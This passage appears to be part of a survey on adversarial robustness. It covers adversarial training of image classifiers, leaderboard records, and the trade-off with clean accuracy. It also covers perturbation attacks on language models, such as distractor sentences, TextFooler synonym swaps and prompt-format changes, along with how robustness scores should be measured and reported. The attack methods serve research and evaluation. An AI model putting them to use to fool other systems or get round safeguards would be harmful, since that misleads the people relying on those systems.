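The third step ignores that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments.

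The linear classifier with the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ can be trained by hand. With a budget of 0.05, the worst change to the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.25) and lowers the score from 0.1 to −0.2. If the right answer is "yes", the loss is log(1 + exp(−score)), which is 0.80 at the altered input. At that input, the loss falls by 0.55 per unit increase in score, so a training step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.55 times the altered input to the weights, which become 2.25, −2.75 and 1.14. The original input now scores 0.36. The worst change lowers that by 0.05 × 6.14 = 0.31, which leaves the score just above zero, so the classifier now answers "yes" throughout the perturbation set.

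### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary digits and digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. Its error rate under that attack was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise and tested them against the same attack. The error rate was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel up or down at random by the full perturbation budget, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount within the budget. Random changes mostly cancel out when a network adds up its inputs, so noisy digits are rarely difficult for it.

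The 17.9% measures resistance to a single-step attack only. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on single-step examples with a large budget adapted to that narrow set of examples and had no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD also required larger networks. The smallest networks gave every digit the same label when trained this way, although they classified digits well after ordinary training.

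"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports CIFAR-10 results for a network ten times as wide as usual. The network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

### Records on RobustBench

The main public leaderboard, RobustBench, tests networks with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because it is meant to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network. It excludes networks that a standard attack tests poorly, such as those with zero gradients. The following CIFAR-10 scores are all for AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

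| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 59.5% |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of generated images | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Better balance between network size and data | 73.7% |
| 2024 | A filter added after training | 75.3% |

The 73.7% comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and the 75.3% from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The same filter raised the top ImageNet score, at 4/255, from 59.6% to 62.1%. Both filtered networks still led the leaderboard when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026 (*VanillaBench*, 2026). The leaderboard contained no network newer than 2024, so someone may have trained a better one without submitting it.

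Amini and colleagues take a network that has already had adversarial training and compute the mean and standard deviation of its internal values on the training images. Their filter then replaces any value close enough to its mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. With a mean of 2 and a threshold of 0.1, for instance, 2.07 becomes 2 but 2.3 stays 2.3. The rationale is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but can be exploited by an attacker. However, the filter's gradient is zero inside the threshold, which could also hinder a gradient-based attack. Amini and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest measured robustness at unchanged clean accuracy, which could favour thresholds that hinder the attack. AutoAttack's one gradient-free component offers some protection against overestimating robustness in this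 way. An attack that skips the filter on the backward pass would be a stricter check. The 73.7% does not depend on the filter.

### Size, data and the predicted ceiling

Larger networks and more training images account for most of the rise in robustness scores since 2017, and both require more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) lists studies in which deeper networks, wider networks and more unlabelled images each improved the robustness of image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now use diffusion models to generate more. Adversarial training also requires more computation because it runs an attack within each training step. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten PGD steps, a common choice, it takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

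They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of this form:

loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if N and D both grew without limit. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The fit suggested that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, while the record holder, with 267 million weights, scored 70.7%. A much larger training run then produced the 73.7%.

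The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic images. Reaching human level, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had already found that larger networks did not become proportionately more robust.

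These predictions extend a curve far beyond the data for one family of networks trained in one way, so they are weak evidence of what a different method could achieve. Amini and colleagues gained another 1.6 points with almost no extra computation, if their score holds up.

The ceiling may also be partly due to flaws in the test. After AutoAttack, the 73.7% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those altered images, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original subject. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

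Three people who work on the project are a small and unusual sample. They also misread more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack did not cause all their errors. Still, the count supports the suspicion that 8/255 is too large a budget for some CIFAR-10 images and suggests that nobody should expect a score of 100%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. Their argument uses an artificial task with the labels +1 and −1. In an illustrative version, one feature equals the label 95% of the time, and a hundred other features are very noisy, each with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

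A classifier that adds up the hundred noisy features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may change each feature by 0.6 can move its average from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The first feature keeps its sign under such a change, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. No classifier can have both advantages. If the reliable feature is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most

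e · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%.

This answers the question for the artificial task, but the answer may be different for photographs. Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in common image collections, images with different labels are too far apart for the usual perturbation budgets to bridge, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes partly from defining robustness as giving the same label everywhere in the perturbation set. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered Goodfellow and colleagues' clean error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%.

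If the replies are right, better training should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) assume that realistic images form a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. They argue that perturbations pointing away from this surface distort the network's decision boundaries unnecessarily. Their method estimates the surface around each training image, then trains on the perturbed images for the half of each batch whose perturbations move furthest along the surface, and on the original images for the rest. They report higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness, though training takes 24% longer. Because the method computes the surface in advance, it cannot easily use random cropping and flipping, which many developers rely on.

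In practice the loss is still considerable. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The averages below include only the 90 robust networks that could be matched with the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

| Test | Average clean accuracy lost (points) | Most robust network, clean | Most robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.9 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
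| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.0 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

About a quarter of the robust networks in the first row had extra training data, which their ordinary counterparts may have lacked, so the true loss of accuracy from adversarial training could be larger. Bunzel also compares each robust network with the best ordinary network of any design. On ImageNet, the leading robust network is 12.2 points behind. This gap is useful for choosing between the two, but it includes the effects of differences in design and data as well as adversarial training.

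Combining clean and robust accuracy into one number hides the trade-off between them. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks training methods by the average of the two. On CIFAR-10, the method AWP has 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, while SOVR has 81.90% and 49.40%. SOVR has the higher plain average, 65.65 to 65.60, but AWP has the higher harmonic mean, 61.9 to 61.6, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower number. A developer who expects few attacks would prefer SOVR, and one who expects many would prefer AWP, whichever average a paper uses.

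### One score at one budget

Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget, and the ranking of two networks can reverse as the budget grows. Suppose fooling network A on four images takes changes of at least 9, 9, 9 and 10 brightness steps, and fooling network B on the same images takes at least 2, 6, 20 and 24. With a budget of 8 steps, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 50%, but with a budget of 12 steps, A's falls to 0% while B's stays at 50%.

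| Network | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 75% | 50% | 50% |

A leaderboard that tests only at 8/255 would rank A far above B. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured the whole curve of accuracy against budget for 30 robust networks, using 1,000 images for each, and found real cases where the ranking depends on the budget. Under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network was 71.1% accurate and another 58.9%, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets.

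They then ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten different budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because a ranking at a budget close to zero is a ranking by clean accuracy, and networks with similar scores may swap places by chance. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair that changed order above the standard budget. The standard ℓ∞ ranking is therefore less arbitrary than the number of changes suggests, at least for somewhat larger budgets.

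A proposed alternative, the Defense Optimality Index, needs no chosen budget. For each image, it uses the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieved. A network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the curve of these best distances. In the example above, the best distances are 9, 9, 20 and 24, which average 15.5. The area under a curve equals the average distance, so A scores 9.25 / 15.5 ≈ 60% and B scores 13 / 15.5 ≈ 84%.

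The index reverses the ranking at 8/255, so it is the wrong guide for anyone who needs protection up to exactly that budget. It weights all budgets equally, including those large enough to change what an image shows. It also depends on which networks are compared, because adding one with larger distances lowers the index of all the others. The curve is more informative, and Scionis and colleagues advise developers to consider where along it they need robustness.

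To measure the curves, they combined several smallest-change searches (minimum-norm attacks). A program built the combination in steps, each time adding the search, or the extra steps for a search, that improved the result most for the computation used. It made these choices on 17 of the networks, and the researchers tested the combination on the other 13. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the combination lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on all 13 at the standard ℓ2 budgets, and by 1.5 points more on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

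Because more searching can only lower a curve, the developer can reject a new network without further tests if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000. However, all the searches in the combination rely on gradients, so a network with masked gradients could appear far more robust than it is.

### From one norm to another

A good score in one norm is often weak evidence of robustness in another. The figures below are AutoAttack accuracies for five of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested. The first two both use the ResNet-18 architecture.

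| Trained against | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| ℓ2 changes | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1 changes | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| ℓ0 changes | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 values from one end of the brightness scale to the other. Training against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 moves each value by at most eight of the scale's 255 steps, which probably explains the 5.3%. The network in the last row was the most robust of the 20 under ℓ0 changes, but it failed almost completely under the other norms.

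Training against several norms did not guarantee good results in each. The network trained against three norms did no better in any column than the one trained only against ℓ2, but the two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether combined training helps. Three ImageNet networks trained only against ℓ∞ changes ranked near the top in all four norms.

MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks with nine types of attack, including colour changes and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each, and ranks them by both average and worst-case results. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that worst-case accuracy in the study introducing this benchmark was below the 10% expected from random guessing. Worst-case accuracy over so many settings depends heavily on how severe the strongest one is, but the ℓ∞-trained network in the table falls below 10% even with only three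 norms at their usual budgets.

### What a published score should state

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if the tests behind them were alike. A published score should therefore come with the following details.

1. **Images.** The dataset, the number of test images and how the researchers chose them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the test images, and its scores came out about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used 1,000 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for a score near 50%.
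2. **Perturbation set.** The norm, the budget and the scale of the pixel values, preferably with the whole curve and results in at least one other norm.
3. **Attack.** Its name, version, steps and restarts, and any adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, a 40-step PGD attack typically leaves accuracy about a point higher than AutoAttack does.
4. **Clean accuracy.** The network's own, measured on the same images, and that of an ordinary network with the same design and training data.
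5. **Training.** The network's size, any extra or generated images, and the norm and budget of the adversarial training.
6. **Date.** When the researchers consulted the leaderboard, if they report a rank or a record.

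## Testing language models with reworded inputs

A tester can brighten a pixel by one step without anyone noticing, but a reader can see even a single-character change to text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) instead defines the set of allowed perturbations by what they must preserve, such as the meaning, the grammar or the impression that nobody has tampered with the text.

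The number of altered words is a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed. Programs looking for errors in BERT, a language model from 2018, made these two changes to film reviews:

| Original | Reworded | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" | "film" becomes "films" | Negative both times |
| "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" | "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Positive, then no longer clear |

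BERT changed its label both times. The first change is plainly an error, but a person might well change the second label too. Whether a new label is wrong also depends on the task. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a sentence's meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

A language model's answers are also harder to score than those of an image classifier, which picks a label from a fixed list. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a paragraph that gives the same answer, and the tester needs a rule that accepts all three.

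### Tests from 2017 to 2024

The models in the following studies are long out of date, so their scores are history, but later tests build on the methods.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They left the question alone and added a sentence to the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model correctly answered "John Elway" until the paragraph also mentioned a Jeff Dean who had played in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and then it answered "Jeff Dean". (Testers also plant hints in prompts to see whether a model uses them, but that measures feature reliance.)

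The average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4% to 36.4% across 16 models. The attack tried up to five sentences per question and kept the most damaging one. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under the same rule, but only to 89.2% with one randomly chosen sentence, so most of their drop came from having several chances to make a mistake. Jia and Liang call the models' weakness "overstability" because the models treated two sentences with different meanings as if they were the same. Adversarial images usually expose the opposite weakness, in which a model treats two images that look the same to people as if they were different.

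Synonym substitution is closer to the attacks on images. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), deletes each word in turn to measure its effect on the model's output. It then replaces words with near-synonyms, starting with the most influential, until the label changes. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews and from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews, using an average of 166 queries per film review. If every word in a 20-word review had ten possible substitutes, there would be 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, versions to try, so a search that fails has tried almost none of them.

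Many of the substitutes were not synonyms in context. Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and the average rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they tightened the limits to match people's judgements, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) also found that four widely used substitution methods produced a large share of invalid words.

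In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed TextFooler's substitutions in context to people, who accepted only 24% of them as preserving the meaning. An attack typically makes several substitutions. If it makes three, the chance that all are acceptable is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Allowing for the actual number of substitutions, Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT were valid. For the worst of the four attack methods, the estimate was about 1%.

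That standard is stricter than necessary for a robustness test, because a negative review can lose its exact meaning and still be negative. Jin and colleagues reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly. So real errors probably made up well over 4% of BERT's changed labels, but far from all of them.

Testers can avoid the problem by writing the changes themselves. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted metamorphic testing to text in a tool called CheckList. They applied it to three commercial services that label text as positive, neutral or negative. These are some of the failure rates:

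| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name: the label should stay the same | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters: the label should stay the same | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a negative sentence: the text should not score as more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar: the label should not be negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

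As with images, a system that always gives the same answer can pass consistency tests. A service that called every text "negative" would pass the first three tests, so a checklist also needs cases like the fourth, where the tester knows a particular label is wrong.

The layout of a prompt, the text a model receives, can also affect accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as spacing, capitals, separators and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Changing the format could also reverse which of two models did better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in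 one format, it trailed by at least two in another 14% of the time.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Across the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15.

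Chance alone could produce gaps that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will differ by about 18 points on average. The gaps show that the models' answers depended on the names and numbers, because otherwise all 50 scores would have been equal, but not that any set was unusually hard. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* recommends basic statistics of this kind for language-model tests. Stronger evidence of fragility is that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, possibly because the originals were in their training data.

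In its best-known result, GSM-Symbolic found that adding one irrelevant clause to a problem reduced models' accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked 945 of the new clauses and labeled only 117 irrelevant. In one rejected clause, a review had reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which a solver might reasonably take into account. On the 117 problems whose clauses passed the check, accuracy fell by no more than two points, which is within the margin of error.

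Both studies tested GPT-4o, so better models can't be the whole explanation, and ambiguous clauses probably caused much of the original drop. But the filter may have made the test too easy. A clause that looks relevant to one language model is also likely to mislead another, so GPT-5.5 may have removed some fair but difficult cases.

### Sensitivity in the model or in the scoring

With a rigid scoring rule, a harmless change of wording can appear to cause an error. Sclar and colleagues mainly scored a model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers, ignoring what it wrote. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared this kind of scoring with having a second language model judge whether each written answer was right. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions.

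On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scored by probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when a judge model scored the answers. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different instructions also rose from about 0.3 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A judge model wasn't necessary for mathematics, where a program that recognised equivalent formulas was about as stable.

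Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people grade Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test. The answers were right under all 12 versions or wrong under all 12 for only 52% of the questions. On ARC-Challenge the figure was 86%. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the model always chose its most probable next word. It was probably close to guessing on many GPQA questions, so a slight rewording could change whether it got them right. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may come more from how answers are scored than from the models themselves. That is a fair description of the averages and rankings, but whether a model answers a particular hard question correctly can still depend on the wording.

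Misread answers cannot explain every case. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. These models write no answers, so a scorer has nothing to misread. By choosing among about 40 instructions per task, the researchers could make any of the six rank first, including those that came last with the standard instructions. None had more than 0.6 billion weights, and larger models may be less sensitive to wording. For models that do write answers, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which even strong models from the open Llama, Mistral and Gemma families did much worse with the least favourable paraphrase. It was often hard to predict which paraphrase that would be.

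### Separating rewording from randomness

Language models usually choose each word at random, in line with the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, however the tester words it. If the tester asks once in each of two wordings, one answer will be right and the other wrong with a probability of

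2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

A tester who attributed every such difference to the rewording would report a 32% failure rate for a model that isn't sensitive to wording.

The remedy is to ask several times in each wording and use the disagreement between identical prompts as a baseline. If p and q are the chances of a right answer in the two wordings, then

disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within a wording = (p − q)².

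| Question | Right, original wording (p) | Right, reworded (q) | Disagreement within a wording | Disagreement between wordings | Due to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the tester knows p and q exactly. If the model answers correctly in nine of ten runs with one wording and five of ten with the other, the 40-point difference has a standard error of about 18 points. A single question is therefore seldom enough to support a conclusion, and the tester should average over many.

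A "worst wording" score needs the same care, because the lowest of 12 scores will be below average even if all 12 came from the same prompt. The fair comparison is with the lowest score from 12 repeats of one prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) studies how such noise changes the way a test ranks prompts. Switching off the randomness would remove most of the noise, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that many reasoning models do not allow this.

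### How consistent the models of 2026 are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combines repeated runs with reworded prompts. The test has 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture. The right answer may differ between variants, but the skill and the difficulty are supposed to stay the same.

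They ran every prompt six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets 16 answers right in a row, four for each prompt in a family. If c of the six answers to a prompt were right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For c = 5 this is 5/15. The family's score is the product over its four prompts, so a single wrong answer among 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%.

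| Model | Right on one try | Right four times on one prompt | Right 16 times across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

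The first five models are the best of the 18 tested. They scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest score.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. Its actual score was 92.4%, because its errors were nearly always on the same few prompts. Repeating a prompt hardly lowered the score, so most of the drop from 97.8% came from requiring correct answers to all four versions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

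Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail others in the same family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one prompt. So the models usually had the skill but failed on one version of the question. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. A reviewer had checked that the variant's logic matched the original's, but people had tried only the original questions, so some variants may be harder for people too.

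Misperceiving pictures is now a bigger weakness than reading comprehension, and it caused about 73% of the wrong answers. On the strictest measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on puzzle families without pictures and 64% to 89% on those with pictures. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the altered detail and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise, much like the overstability reported in 2017.

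Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't indicate how often these models fail in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without a calculator, but nobody asked them the same question 16 times. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the strictest measure at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at its lowest, so published scores should include the setting.

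### Whether worst-case tests are possible

Four versions of a question are a tiny fraction of the ways to ask it, and a worst-case test would have to search the rest. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than it was for image classifiers. The team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the defences for images. Much of the argument concerns prompts that people write to make a model produce something its developer has tried to prevent.

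An image classifier fails when it mislabels an image whose pixel values have each changed by no more than a set limit, such as 8/255 of their range. With a language model, the failure may be a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition, and researchers seldom limit the input because any text might produce one. Finding failures is also harder because words can't change by small amounts, which makes gradients much less useful. People writing prompts by hand still find worse failures than programs do.

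Another language model then usually scores the answers, and it can be wrong or open to attack itself. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the scoring model may look almost perfect because both miss the same failures. A model that refuses every request would also look safe, so the tester has to measure whether it is still useful. Companies often update their models without notice, which makes the test impossible to repeat.

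Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that small changes to images were always a toy problem, and that the new difficulties arise only because researchers have moved on to the real one. They agree that real attacks are worth studying, but say scientific progress needs narrower problems that researchers can define exactly. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be progress against typical attacks, but that most models still fail against the worst ones.

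The dispute over TextFooler supports them, since researchers could not agree on which changes were valid even for positive and negative reviews. Their point about scoring applies less when a question has one short right answer. In Humanity's First Exam, a second model checked the answers marked wrong and found that only 3% might be right. Searching for the worst-case rewording remains the harder problem. A tester can make the search manageable by publishing a fixed list of, say, 50 rewordings of each question and counting a question as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly. Such a list defines the worst case, as the grid of 775 rotations and shifts does for images, but only among the wordings it contains.

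## Explaining why small changes have large effects

Researchers have attributed adversarial examples to flaws in individual networks, to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and to the training data. The cause affects what a developer can fix. Better training may remove a flaw in an individual network, but if networks fail because they use faint patterns that do predict the label, a more accurate network could be just as fragile. Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

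### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues compared their rare pockets of error to the rational numbers, which lie close to every real number. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) points out that this comparison doesn't explain why a classifier would have such pockets.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 by different distances in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The model gave wrong answers across a wide, unbroken range of distances. If adversarial examples lay in tiny, isolated pockets, moving the image a little further in the same direction should have taken it out of the pocket.

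When Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier, the two agreed on the wrong label in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. Pockets peculiar to one network don't explain this agreement, because they should lie in different places in another. An ensemble of twelve networks also misread 91.1% of the digits altered to fool it, even though averaging should cancel out the quirks of individual networks. Isolated pockets may exist, but they can't account for most of the adversarial examples that attacks find.

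### Many small contributions to one sum

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. A perturbation δ changes a linear classifier's score by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or 0.0314. The score then shifts by

worst direction: 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.96

random signs, typically: √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.017.

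In the worst direction, all 3,072 contributions have the same sign, so they add up. When the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of their number. Almost no random change of this size would alter the classification of an image with a score of 0.5, but the worst one would.

Neural networks aren't linear, but developers favour components such as ReLU that behave almost linearly, because they make training easier. If this near-linearity explains adversarial examples, a single gradient step should often be enough to fool a network, and in practice it often is. Adversarial examples should also transfer between networks trained for the same task, because those networks learn similar weights, and a strongly non-linear classifier should cope better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a classifier, whose confidence fades with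 distance from a learned centre. It still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

According to Barati and colleagues, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin showed that not every linear classifier is vulnerable and that larger images do not necessarily make the problem worse, although the argument seems to imply both. They did this partly by building a linear classifier without the weakness. Size alone is not decisive because if we enlarge a picture by turning each pixel into four identical ones and keep the same weights, the worst shift becomes four times as large, but so does the picture's own score.

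The linear account is accurate for very small changes. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) measured how many extra errors an attack causes as its budget ε grows. The extra error followed A·εᴮ for both the fast gradient sign method and PGD, with B between 0.9 and 1.3, so halving a small budget roughly halved the extra errors. On ImageNet, attacks with a budget of a fifth of one brightness step, which is too fine for an ordinary image file to store, caused 10% to 25% extra errors.

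Cubuk and colleagues trace the large effect of small changes to the gap between a network's two highest logits. The logits respond almost linearly to small perturbations, and every network leaves some images with a gap close to zero. Even a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels showed the same curve of error against perturbation size on its training images, so the effect doesn't depend on learning anything true about digits. The curve flattens for larger perturbations, where they suspect a different mechanism takes over.

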